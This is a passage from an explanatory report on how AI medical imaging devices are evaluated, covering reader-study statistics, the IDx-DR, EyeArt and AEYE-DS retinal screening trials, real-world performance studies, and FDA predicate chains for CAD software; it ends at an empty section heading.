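Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, planned a hypothetical study with five readers and an 80% chance of detecting a true AUC difference of 0.05. The study needs 213 cases if its conclusions are to apply to other readers and other patients, 166 if they are to apply to other readers but only those cases, and 126 if they are to apply to other patients but only those five readers.

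### The uncertainty in the average gain

The usual statistical method comes from Obuchowski and Rockette. For one reader, the measured gain is her AUC with the software minus her AUC without it. Her general skill affects both figures and cancels out. What remains is how much the software helps her in particular, plus the errors in her two measured AUCs. The variance of her gain is therefore 2[V(TR) + V(e) − Cov1]. Different readers' gains are also correlated, because they read the same cases, and the covariance between any two of them is 2(Cov2 − Cov3). Averaging over r readers gives:

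Variance of the average gain = (2/r) × [V(TR) + V(e) − Cov1 + (r − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]

The table defines each term and gives values that the simulation paper *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* reports. They come from a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery, on MRI scans of 114 patients. The study compared two kinds of MRI, with average AUCs of 0.897 and 0.941, but the arithmetic is the same for comparing reading without and with software.

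| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| V(TR) | How much the true gain varies between readers (half the variance of their true gains) | 0.000208 |
| V(e) | Variance of the error in one reader's AUC under one condition, due to the choice of cases and her own inconsistency | 0.000788 |
| Cov1 | Covariance between the errors of the same reader under the two conditions | 0.000341 |
| Cov2 | Covariance between the errors of two readers under the same condition | 0.000339 |
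| Cov3 | Covariance between the errors of two readers under different conditions | 0.000236 |

The calculation for five readers is:

- Term in brackets: 0.000208 + 0.000788 − 0.000341 + 4 × (0.000339 − 0.000236) = 0.001067
- Variance: (2/5) × 0.001067 = 0.000427
- Standard error: √0.000427 = 0.0207

The margin of error for a 95% confidence interval is the standard error multiplied by a value from the t distribution that depends on the degrees of freedom. Hillis's formula gives (r − 1) × [0.001067 ÷ 0.000552]², or about 15 degrees of freedom, where 0.000552 is V(TR) + V(e) − Cov1 − Cov2 + Cov3. The multiplier is then 2.13 and the margin of error is 0.044. The measured gain is also 0.044, so the interval runs from about 0.000 to 0.088. From the original data, Hillis and Schartz give an interval of −0.0004 to 0.088 and a p-value of 0.052, so the study narrowly fails to show a difference at the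 usual 5% threshold.

An analyst interested only in these five radiologists would leave out V(TR) and use a multiplier of 1.96. The interval would then run from 0.008 to 0.080, and the result would be statistically significant with the same data. A reported p-value is thus hard to interpret unless the company explains which populations its analysis covers.

A company also can't make up for too few cases by adding readers. As r grows, the variance in the formula approaches 2(Cov2 − Cov3), or 0.000206 in this example. Even with unlimited readers, the margin of error would be about 0.028, too wide to detect a gain of 0.02 reliably. Extra cases can't fully replace readers either. As the number of cases grows, V(e) and the covariances shrink to zero, but 2V(TR)/r remains, and with three readers it leaves a margin of error of about 0.05. This is why Hillis and Schartz found that even 2,000 cases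 would not be enough for their hypothetical study with three readers.

The numbers would differ in a study of diagnostic software. Readers see the same images in both conditions, which should make their errors in the two conditions more alike and bring Cov2 − Cov3 closer to zero. But all readers in the aided condition see the same marks, so a misleading mark can push many of them towards the same mistake.

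### An example: software for wrist fractures

OsteoDetect, from Imagen Technologies, helps clinicians find fractures of the distal radius, the wrist end of a forearm bone. The FDA authorised it in May 2018 through the De Novo route. Yuba and Iwasaki list its evidence as a retrospective, fully crossed reader study with 24 readers and 200 X-ray cases. Each reader interpreted each case twice, for a total of 9,600 interpretations.

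| | Without OsteoDetect | With OsteoDetect |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Sensitivity | 74% | 80% |
| Specificity | 88% | 91% |

With the software, readers found six more of every 100 fractures and raised three fewer false alarms per 100 wrists without a fracture. The improvement in both matters because software that merely made readers more willing to diagnose a fracture would have raised sensitivity but lowered specificity. Even with the software, readers missed a fifth of the fractures.

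This gain is typical of the period. Yuba and Iwasaki's survey of early devices includes seven retrospective reader studies of software for fractures or breast cancer, each with 14 to 24 readers and 175 to 390 cases. The AUC rose by 0.02 to 0.06 in all seven. The survey lists only authorised products, so it would leave out software whose studies failed, and these figures can't show how often assistive software helps.

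### Reading at real disease rates

Readers who realise that disease is common in an enriched set may look harder or call more cases positive than they would in a clinic. The FDA warns of this "context bias", more often called the prevalence effect. It can distort sensitivity, specificity and the AUC, even though enrichment does not change these measures for software tested alone.

If enrichment only makes readers more vigilant, much of the bias may cancel out, since the same readers work under the same conditions with and without the software. But enrichment also makes the software's marks appear more useful than they would in a clinic. Suppose the software marks 90% of cancers and 10% of normal mammograms. In a study with 100 cancers and 100 normal cases, it marks 90 cancers and 10 normal cases, so 90% of marked cases have cancer. In a clinic where 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, it marks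 about five cancers and 99 normal cases per 1,000 women, so only about 5% of marked cases have cancer. A radiologist who has good reason to take every mark seriously in the study might start to dismiss marks after a few weeks in the clinic, including those on real cancers.

### Reading in a laboratory, under time pressure and over months

Readers in a retrospective study also know that their answers will not affect any patient. In a 2008 study of the "laboratory effect," Gur and colleagues compared radiologists' readings of mammograms in the clinic with their readings of the same mammograms in an experiment. The radiologists were more accurate in the clinic and differed less from one another.

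It is hard to predict how this affects the measured benefit of software. If readers are less careful when nothing is at stake, they will miss more on their own, so the software will have more to find and the study will exaggerate its benefit. But readers who know that investigators are studying their use of the software may check its marks unusually carefully, and the study will then understate how often wrong marks mislead people. There is some evidence that results can change outside the laboratory. Yuba and Iwasaki cite a randomised trial of software for detecting cataracts, in which the software was less accurate than in the pilot study.

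Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million mammogram readings from Norway's screening programme. Radiologists produced fewer true positives and fewer false positives later in a batch. A reader study with short sessions and no deadline would not capture this effect of workload. Software might help most late in a long batch, when radiologists flag fewer cancers by themselves, but they might also be least inclined to check its output then.

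A reader study also can't show what happens after months of use. The readers typically receive brief training and then see a few hundred cases, so they have little time to learn where the software is unreliable or to become complacent. They also encounter only the errors that the software happens to make on those cases. If it misses 10 of 100 cancers, only those ten cases show how readers respond to a miss, which is why other investigators have run experiments with deliberately wrong outputs.

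Field tests can address many of these problems, and investigators have since measured outcomes in practice for mammography software. The FDA acknowledges in its guidance that the clinic is difficult to reproduce in a laboratory. A retrospective reader study is good evidence that software can help clinicians under favourable conditions, but much weaker evidence of how much it helps in daily work.

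### How rigorous the studies are and how much companies publish

Outsiders often judge the evidence for a device from the summary that the FDA publishes when it clears the product. In their preprint *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices*, Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute argue that this confuses rigour, the quality of the testing, with transparency, how much of it the public can see. They write that some conclusions about rigour may instead reflect how little was made public. Both have helped develop FDA-cleared devices, and they base the argument partly on "unwritten rules" they learned from that work.

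Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reports on an analysis of 903 AI-enabled devices, of which 505 (56%) had clinical performance studies available when the FDA cleared them. Some of the other 44% may also have been tested on clinical data, because companies may have given the FDA studies that the public summaries leave out. Carey, in *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards*, describes the version of Diab and Lotter's paper that appeared in a radiology journal in September 2025. Diab and Lotter suspect that nearly all AI software for taking measurements from scans was tested on clinical data, even where the summary doesn't mention it. They also find that companies disclose less when they modify a device and submit a new 510(k).

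Diab and Lotter are right that the lack of a description doesn't prove that no study was done. Their experience as developers is useful evidence about what the FDA expects, but it doesn't let outsiders verify how any particular product was tested. Hospitals also need the details even if the testing was excellent. For instance, a hospital with mostly junior radiologists would want to know whether the readers in the study were specialists.

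Disclosure shows little sign of improving. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 519 FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on several principles of trustworthy AI. Newer summaries were no more likely to cover at least three of the principles (odds ratio 1.02 per year, 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.19).

Lunde's review, described earlier, found few registered trials of any kind, and AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had one. This suggests that few radiology products have gone through the more rigorous test of a prospective trial. It does not mean that reader studies are rare. A retrospective reader study enrols no new patients, so a company has little reason to register it.

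Diab and Lotter propose changes on both fronts. To improve transparency, they would make companies complete a reporting checklist for each 510(k) summary, and they would create an independent database of performance results. To improve rigour, they would:

- stop allowing makers of AI measurement software to rely only on artificial test objects instead of patients' scans;
- require reader studies for AI that removes noise from images or reconstructs them;
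- require prospective studies for software that interprets radiology images autonomously, while still accepting retrospective studies for assistive software.

The last proposal is open to challenge. A retrospective study's greatest weakness is that people may behave differently in a clinic, and this matters most for assistive software, because its benefit depends on how clinicians respond to it. Autonomous software can do more damage when it is wrong, because no reader is there to catch the error, and this is still a good reason to test it prospectively.

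## Standalone tests: what the software must show by itself

If no clinician interprets the image, a company has no readers to study, so it must measure the software's own accuracy. A standalone test does this by comparing the software's output with the reference standard. The best-known example is the main trial of IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), software that detects diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. Early treatment can save a patient's sight, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye exams as often as doctors recommend. Testing at the family doctor's office could reach many of the others.

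### How the IDx-DR trial worked

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 adults with diabetes, none previously diagnosed with retinopathy, at ten US primary care practices. The manufacturer, IDx, paid for the trial, and the FDA gave input on its design. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial began and withheld the images and results from the company until it ended.

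The practices' own staff operated the system after four hours of training. None had photographed an eye before. They took two photographs of each eye, and the software reported within seconds whether the images were good enough. After three failed attempts, the operator dilated the patient's pupils with eye drops and could try three more times. About 24% of patients needed the drops. The trial therefore measured how well the software worked with a particular camera and newly trained staff, which is closer to what a clinic would buy than the software alone.

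The reference standard used much better images than the software received. Expert photographers took wide-angle stereo photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina, and also scanned its thickness. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without seeing the software's results. A patient counted as diseased if either eye had diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina, or more than mild retinopathy. US guidelines recommend that these patients see a specialist, while patients with no or mild retinopathy can wait a year for another exam.

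This choice of reference standard made the test harder. The software's sensitivity was 87% in the trial, compared with 97% for an almost identical version in a laboratory study where experts graded the same photographs that the software analysed. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the wider reference photographs, the better images taken by expert photographers, and the recruitment of patients in advance instead of from an existing image collection. Measured sensitivity also depends on the grading scheme. A 2025 review, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*, gives IDx-DR's sensitivity as 91% under one scheme and 68% under another.

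### What the trial found

Investigators could compare the software with the reference standard for 819 patients.

| | More than mild disease | No or mild disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software positive | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Software negative | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

These counts give a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. The official results, which come from a statistical model, are 87.2% sensitivity (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and 90.7% specificity (88.3% to 92.7%). The official specificity is higher because the model corrects for the trial's deliberate recruitment of extra high-risk patients.

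The paper's abstract compares these figures with endpoints of 85% and 82.5%, but to succeed, the trial only had to show with statistical confidence that sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%. The investigators used the higher figures as alternative hypotheses to plan the size of the trial. The difference matters for sensitivity, because its confidence interval extends below 85%. The trial gives strong evidence that the software finds more than three quarters of cases, but it doesn't rule out a true sensitivity of, say, 83%. The confidence interval for specificity lies entirely above 82.5%.

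The software flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, including all 16 with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form. The other 24 patients it missed had less severe disease, which another test a year later might catch in time if they come back.

The software also looks for only one disease. Six of the 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, received a negative result, as did 13 of the 26 patients with deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration. The trial wasn't designed to assess these conditions and the numbers are small, but a specialist examining the same eyes might have noticed these signs.

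Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had sensitivities of only 33%, 34% and 73%. If those figures are typical, the software may well be better than the exam it replaces. But the studies involved different patients, and no ophthalmologist examined the trial's patients for comparison.

### How to count unreadable images

A standalone test also needs a rule for patients who get no result. In the trial, 852 patients had a completed reference grading, and the software rejected the images of 33 of them after all the retakes. The main analysis excluded these patients, and the trial reported separately that the software could read the images of 96.1% of patients.

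Ten of the 33 patients with unreadable images had more than mild disease. If a clinic sends every such patient to a specialist, those ten count as caught, and sensitivity becomes 183 out of 208, or 88.0%. The other 23 are unnecessary referrals, and specificity falls to 556 out of 644, or 86.3%. If the clinic does nothing about unreadable images, the ten are missed and sensitivity falls to 83.2%. The trial's headline accuracy does not reflect what a clinic does with these patients, though that choice matters a good deal to them.

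A further 40 patients lacked a completed reference grading. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the software had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7% and its specificity 89.8%, which would still have met the trial's criteria for success.

### Predictive values at different disease rates

Of the 238 patients with a positive result, 173 had the disease, so the positive predictive value was 72.7%. Of the 581 with a negative result, 556 did not have the disease, so the negative predictive value was 95.7%.

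These values apply to a group in which 24.2% of patients (198 of 819) had more than mild disease, though the paper prints 23.8%. The paper describes the sample as representative of Americans with diabetes, but its disease rate seems unlikely to be representative, because 319 of the 819 patients came from the effort to recruit people with poorly controlled blood sugar. Of the other 500, 97 (19.4%) had more than mild disease.

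The table applies the trial's raw sensitivity and specificity to lower disease rates.

| Share of patients with the disease | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 24.2% (all analysed patients) | 72.7% | 95.7% |
| 19.4% (without the extra high-risk patients) | 66.8% | 96.7% |
| 10% | 48.1% | 98.5% |
| 5% | 30.5% | 99.3% |

If 10% of patients had the disease, a practice that tested 1,000 would refer about 182 to a specialist, 94 of them unnecessarily, and would wrongly reassure about 13 others. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of the 1,000 would otherwise have had an eye exam.

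### The special controls for retinal software

By authorising IDx-DR, the FDA created a new device type, the "retinal diagnostic software device". The special controls are in section 886.1100 of the federal device regulations, which the eCFR, the government's online edition, reproduces. A manufacturer must:

- document the software and its algorithms, the camera specifications it needs, its cybersecurity, and its safeguards against component failures and operator mistakes;
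- provide clinical data on sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, with confidence intervals, under the expected conditions of use;
- measure how much results vary between operators and between cameras;
- supply a training programme and test how well it prepares users;
- write a protocol that describes which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness;
- describe the clinical testing and results in the labelling, and warn that the device gives only a screening diagnosis and that patients must be told to get follow-up care.

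The regulation sets no minimum accuracy. The FDA discussed the thresholds for IDx-DR's trial with the company, and a later product can have different ones. The regulation also does not require a comparison with clinicians or surveillance after sale. An unusual amount of it concerns the person operating the camera, which makes sense because nobody else is likely to notice a problem with the images.

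### EyeArt and AEYE-DS

Two other companies have since brought autonomous retinal software to the US market. Eyenuk's EyeArt received 510(k) clearance in August 2020 under the regulation created for IDx-DR, according to the FDA's clearance letter, *K200667* (2020). AEYE Health's AEYE-DS received clearance in 2022 and again in 2024. In mid-2026, Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* still reported only three retinal systems with FDA authorisation.

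| | IDx-DR | EyeArt | AEYE-DS, desktop camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients entering the trial | 900 | 942 | 531 |
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 95.5% | 93.0% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 86.5% | 91.4% |
| Patients with readable images | 96.1% | 98.6% | 99.1% |

The EyeArt results come from Yuba and Iwasaki, who reserve "standalone" for tests on previously collected images and therefore group the IDx-DR and EyeArt trials with reader studies. But clinicians' readings did not affect the software's results in either trial.

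The newer products look better, but the trials are hard to compare. Physics World's *Commercial AI system enables autonomous detection of vision-threatening diabetic retinopathy* reports that EyeArt's trial took place at six primary care centres, six general ophthalmology centres and three retina centres. Patients at an eye clinic may have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect, and the staff may take better photographs.

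The main problem with the evidence for AEYE-DS is that few patients had the disease. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), most of them from the company, report percentages in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* that correspond to 53 detected cases out of 57, compared with 173 out of 198 for IDx-DR. The confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 83% to 97% and overlaps heavily with IDx-DR's. The intervals for sensitivity and specificity both lie above the goals the company had set, which were 82% and 87% respectively.

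The AEYE-DS trial also shows the effect of a lower disease rate. Only 12.3% of its patients had more than mild disease, and the positive predictive value was 60%, even though both sensitivity and specificity were higher than in the IDx-DR trial.

AEYE-DS may have a bigger advantage in convenience. It needs one photograph per eye instead of two, and 88% of patients in the main trial did not need eye drops. It also works with a handheld camera. In two further company studies of the handheld version, sensitivity was 92% and 93%, and specificity was 94% and 89%. These studies were smaller, and their confidence intervals for sensitivity extended down to 79% and 80%, so it is less certain that the handheld version meets the 82% goal. One of them also reused 317 patients from the desktop trial, so its sample was not independent.

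To test consistency, three beginners each photographed about 20 patients repeatedly, using two cameras of the same model. Different operators got the same result 98% of the time with the desktop camera and 95% with the handheld one. The special controls require this kind of evidence, although about 20 patients at one site is a small sample.

A change of camera can greatly affect a system's accuracy. The maker of IDx-DR developed a handheld successor, LumineticsGo, and tested it at eight primary care sites in 2023. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the new camera as taking one image per eye, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, who work on a competing product, report that LumineticsGo had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 82%, both lower than IDx-DR's.

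### How retinal software has performed in routine care

The largest independent test took place in London. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reports how eight commercial systems performed on images from about 200,000 screening visits. The investigators had no commercial interest in any of the systems, and no developer had used the images for training. The investigators invited 25 manufacturers, so the eight that accepted may be the more confident ones. The maker of IDx-DR was invited but did not take part.

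EyeArt found 98.2% of the cases that the English programme's human graders considered serious enough to refer, but it also flagged 39.8% of the visits without referable disease. Its false-positive rate in its US trial had been 13.5%. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of disease, since the English programme does not refer patients who have only mild retinopathy, and EyeArt flagged 84.5% of those. But it also flagged 26.4% of the visits in which graders saw no retinopathy.

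Across the eight systems, sensitivity ranged from 83.7% to 98.7% and the false-positive rate from 13.5% to 69.5%. All eight detected at least 95.8% of proliferative cases, the most advanced disease. A false alarm would do less harm in this programme than in a US primary care office. Rudnicka and colleagues propose using the software to remove low-risk patients from the graders' queue, so a human would examine the flagged images before anyone sent the patient to hospital. Patients the software cleared would get no human grading, as in ordinary autonomous use.

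Other results for EyeArt fall between the US trial and the London test. Eyes On Eyecare (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 17 studies, covering 162,695 examinations, that found a pooled sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 81%. A pilot study in Oslo, *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI Grading*, found a sensitivity of 89.7% and specificity of 83.0% for disease that needed referral.

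IDx-DR had more trouble with image quality in a German diabetes hospital than in the US trial. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) studied 875 inpatients. Staff could not get a full set of images from 10.5% of them, and the software rejected the images of another 26.1%. The remaining 63.4% received a diagnosis, compared with 96.1% in the US trial.

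The German investigators did not allow eye drops, or retakes after the software rejected an image, to imitate a busy clinic. In the US trial, only 64.7% of patients completed the photographs on the first try, almost the same as the German figure. Much of the difference between the two studies may therefore come from the retakes and drops rather than the software. A clinic that skips these steps to save time should not expect the US trial's results.

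The operator's practice also affected how often the software could analyse images. On a medical student's first day with the camera, the software could not analyse 46.9% of the patients' images. This fell to zero by the fourth day but rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months. Pupil size also mattered, as the software could diagnose only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 millimetres.

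Among the patients who did receive a diagnosis, IDx-DR rated the disease as more severe than an ophthalmologist did in 41.0% of cases and as less severe in 4.8%. These figures overstate the error rate for a US clinic because the European version reports four grades of severity. Calling a healthy eye mildly diseased therefore counts as an error, whereas the US version would give a correct negative result. Hunfeld and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a physician should continue to supervise the system, especially because of its false positives.

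A correct result helps only if the patient acts on it. Galindez, Wang and colleagues reviewed the records of 225 patients in New Orleans whom staff had screened with LumineticsCore (*Evaluation of the Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*). Of those with positive results, 29.8% did not attend their eye appointment.

That may still be an improvement on ordinary care. A 2026 meta-analysis of six studies, *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to follow up on a referral after AI-assisted screening (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). Results varied widely between studies, and four of the studies also used the immediate result to encourage patients to seek care, so the increase can't be attributed to the software alone. Johns Hopkins Medicine's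 *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) describes an exploratory study in which African American patients were more likely to receive a referral if a clinic screened them with AI, though a referral helps only patients who need it and attend.

Few American patients have had such a test. In the US billing data that Eyes On Eyecare cites, the code for automated retinal analysis accounted for 3,440 of 154,136 instances of diabetic eye imaging, or about 2%.

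### ChestLink and DERM in Europe

European manufacturers have extended autonomous software beyond retinal imaging. One of them, Oxipit, makes ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays. Oxipit recommends that a hospital first run ChestLink on past images, then let it draft reports under supervision, and only then let it report alone.

Outsiders cannot see exactly what evidence supported ChestLink's CE mark, but a later independent study, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023), compared the software with expert radiologists on X-rays from Danish hospitals. The software very rarely cleared an abnormal X-ray, but it cleared only a minority of the normal ones. A more cautious threshold makes the software safer but saves radiologists less work.

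DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses magnified photographs of skin lesions. Hospitals use it for patients urgently referred by their family doctors with suspected skin cancer. If DERM classifies a lesion as benign, a hospital can discharge the patient without a dermatologist's review, although some hospitals have kept that review as a precaution. The evidence for DERM includes data from its use in the National Health Service (NHS) and studies in British hospitals that compared its results with biopsies.

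In 2025 DERM obtained a CE mark in class III, the highest European risk class. The same year, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, recommended its use for three years while hospitals collect more evidence. One gap in the evidence was its accuracy on black and brown skin. Such conditional approval lets patients benefit early, but it means some of the evidence about autonomous use will come from patients the software has already discharged.

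### Why triage software needs only a standalone test

Triage software is assistive, but its main evidence is a standalone test. In Yuba and Iwasaki's survey of early devices, all 31 US authorisations for triage software relied on such a test.

The software's only job is to flag the right scans, which can be tested without a reader. Unlike a CADe product, it isn't meant to change how the radiologist interprets the scan, so a reader study of her accuracy would measure a benefit that the company doesn't claim.

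ContaCT, an early example from Viz.ai, looks for blocked large arteries in the brain and alerts a specialist. The FDA authorised it in February 2018 through the De Novo route, after a test on 300 scans in which it had a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 89.6%. These figures are close to IDx-DR's, but the evidence is weaker because Viz.ai used existing scans, whereas IDx recruited new patients and had inexperienced staff photograph them. Of the 45 authorisations in the survey, only three rested on prospective studies: IDx-DR, EyeArt and the polyp detector GI Genius.

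The lighter requirement is reasonable if the radiologist will soon read the scan anyway. But a standalone test doesn't show whether patients get treatment sooner, which is the point of triage. Across the 16 authorisations for brain scans, the average sensitivity was 93.6% and the average specificity 92.8%. If software with these averages sorted 1,000 head scans, 50 of which showed a bleed, it would flag about 47 of the bleeds and 68 scans without one, so most of the scans it moved forward would be false alarms. The three patients with missed bleeds might then wait behind all 115 flagged scans. A test on stored scans cannot measure the effect on waiting times, because that depends on how busy the hospital is.

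The FDA authorised GI Genius after a randomised trial, but Yuba and Iwasaki found that Japan's regulator approved similar polyp-detection software on standalone tests alone, including one product that its maker tested on 12 hours of recorded video containing 300 lesions. That test shows that the software can find polyps in a recording, but not whether doctors find more polyps when they use it.

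## Predicates and how a new device relies on an older one

IDx-DR, ContaCT and OsteoDetect were each the first of their type, so the FDA had to judge them without a predicate. Later products usually have one and can take the faster 510(k) route. For AI-enabled devices authorised in 2024, the median time from submission to decision was 151 days for a 510(k) and 372 days for a De Novo request (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*).

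### The test for substantial equivalence

FDA reviewers compare a new product with its predicate by working through a sequence of questions:

1. Is the predicate legally on the US market? It can be a device from before the 1976 law, one that the FDA has cleared or authorised through De Novo, or one that the agency has moved down from class III. It can't be a device that still requires premarket approval.
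2. Does the new product have the same intended use? If not, it is not equivalent, however similar the software is.
3. Does it have the same technological characteristics? If so, reviewers can usually find it equivalent.
4. If the technology differs, do the differences raise different questions of safety or effectiveness? If they do, the product is not equivalent.
5. If they don't, are the company's test methods sound, and do the results show that the product is as safe and effective as the predicate?

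If a product fails, it stays in class III, and the company has to request De Novo classification or apply for premarket approval.

The fourth question allows a new AI device to differ considerably from its predicate. Two neural networks for finding lung nodules may have different designs and training data, but reviewers need to know the same things about both, such as how many nodules each one finds and how many false marks it makes. Software that kept retraining itself would raise different questions, as the FDA said in its order on skin-lesion devices.

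### What a new CAD product inherits and what it must prove

The predicate determines the new product's device type, class and special controls. The company doesn't have to show that these controls are adequate for this kind of software, because the FDA decided they were when it created the device type.

The company must meet the controls with its own evidence, even if its product resembles an older one. For a CADe product, it must describe the algorithm and its limitations, measure the software's accuracy on its own, and show that readers do better with it. The test set needs enough cases from important subgroups, such as patients with other diseases or images from different scanners. The labelling must describe the intended patients and users, how to read with the software, and when it is likely to fail.

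A newer product can still rely on some of the older product's evidence. The regulation allows "standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons, or a reader study, as applicable". A company that updates its own product might show that the new version marks nearly all the lesions the old one marked, plus a few more. The claim that such marks help radiologists would then depend largely on the old version's reader study.

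### From wrist fractures to collapsed lungs

*Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) traced the predicates of 98 CAD products that the FDA cleared up to October 2023. One chain starts with OsteoDetect, the wrist-fracture software, and ends with software for pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the chest.

| Product | FDA number | What it looks for | Main change from its predicate |
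|---|---|---|---|
| OsteoDetect | DEN180005 | Wrist fractures | None (first of its type) |
| FractureDetect | K193417 | Fractures in many bones | More body parts |
| BoneView | K212365 | Fractures in many bones | Another company's algorithm |
| Critical Care | K223491 | Pneumothorax | Another disease and organ |

For OsteoDetect, the company tested the algorithm alone on 1,000 X-rays and also ran a reader study, according to the FDA. For FractureDetect, the same company used 11,970 X-rays covering every body part and view in the intended use. Innolitics' *FractureDetect (FX)* reports that the software had a sensitivity of 95.1% and a specificity of 89.3%, and that the company also tested whether it improved readers' performance. The larger test set makes sense because good results on wrists would be weak evidence of accuracy on hips.

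Another branch starts with Transpara, which looks for breast cancer on mammograms but used OsteoDetect, a bone product, as its predicate. Other companies then used Transpara as theirs, mostly for breast products, though the branch also includes one for prostate cancer.

Youssef and colleagues call these changes of disease a mismatch. Carey's *FDA issues final order reclassifying radiological CAD software* quotes the FDA's definition of OsteoDetect's device type, which covers software that helps clinicians find and characterise "fracture, lesions, or other disease-specific findings". This is broader than the fracture-only type that Youssef and colleagues describe. The agency added the definition to the federal regulations only in June 2025, but the classification had applied since 24 May 2018, according to FR Tracker (2025), a site that follows federal rules. A breast product could therefore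 cite a wrist product under the rules, and Youssef and colleagues accept that such claims may satisfy the FDA's definition of equivalence.

Their objection is stronger as a criticism of the definition. Evidence that one product finds broken wrists doesn't show that another finds breast cancer, and the two products' accuracy figures are hard to compare because missing 10% of wrist fractures does a very different amount of harm from missing 10% of breast cancers. When the new product is for a different condition, the predicate provides little beyond a regulatory category, so confidence that the new product works depends almost entirely on its own tests and on how carefully the FDA reviews them.

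### The 2020 move of some CADe software to class II

Until 2020, companies needed premarket approval for some of the oldest kinds of CADe. In January of that year the FDA moved four uses from class III to class II: finding breast cancer on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound, lung nodules on X-rays and tooth decay on X-rays. In its order, *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), the agency cited nearly 20 years of experience with these products. It had received no adverse event reports about them in the previous ten years and had classified only one recall, of a product distributed without approval.

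One commenter wanted special controls that would require companies to collect data after sale when necessary, retrain clinicians periodically and run a quality assurance process. The FDA declined, saying that the existing controls were sufficient and that it could still order surveillance of a class II device under certain conditions.

The lack of adverse event reports is weak evidence of safety. Radiologists who disagree with the software about a finding rarely interrupt their work to report the disagreement, as the American College of Radiology (2026), a professional association, has since pointed out. They just write their own conclusion in the radiology report.

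The order also let manufacturers of new CADe products cite older devices as predicates. Youssef and colleagues traced all six CADe products in their study back to RapidScreen RS-2000, which had reached the market through premarket approval. A 510(k) could not have relied on it as a predicate while its device type was in class III.

The FDA considered exempting the newly reclassified products from the 510(k) requirement, as the law allows for class II devices, but decided that review before sale was still necessary. Five years later, Harrison.ai asked it to reconsider.

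### What happens over many generations

Muehlematter and colleagues (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, mapped the predicate networks of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. They traced more than a third of these devices to a first-generation predicate that had no AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one generation to the next, which they considered a safety concern. They found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI, though a recall depends on someone noticing the fault.

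Almarie and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024. That year's 510(k) devices with identifiable predicates relied on 141 different predicates, 50 of which were not AI-enabled. This share may be somewhat too high, because the investigators counted a predicate as AI-enabled only if it was on the FDA's list, which is incomplete. The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years, and only 14 of the 141 were predicates for more than one new device that year. At that pace, a chain of predicates can pass through four or five generations in a decade.

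Small losses could add up along such a chain. Suppose the first product raises radiologists' average AUC by 0.05, and each successor raises it by 0.01 less than its predicate, a difference too small for an ordinary reader study to detect. The fifth product would raise the AUC by only 0.01, although every company could report that its product performed about as well as the one before. The special control for CADe limits this decline because each product must also improve on unaided reading. The two network studies tracked predicates and tasks rather than accuracy, so they can't show whether real chains decline this way.

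Applied Radiology's *Is the 510(k) Pathway Robust Enough for the Era of AI?* raises a different problem. If the FDA orders a predicate off the market, products that relied on it can stay on sale, because the agency treats each cleared device individually. This is less alarming for AI than it sounds, because a fault in one company's training data need not affect another company's network. Withdrawing every product that relied on the predicate would also remove good products along with bad ones. But the FDA should at least check those products if they share the source of the fault, such as a test method that hid errors.

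### Why an autonomous product needs its own kind of predicate

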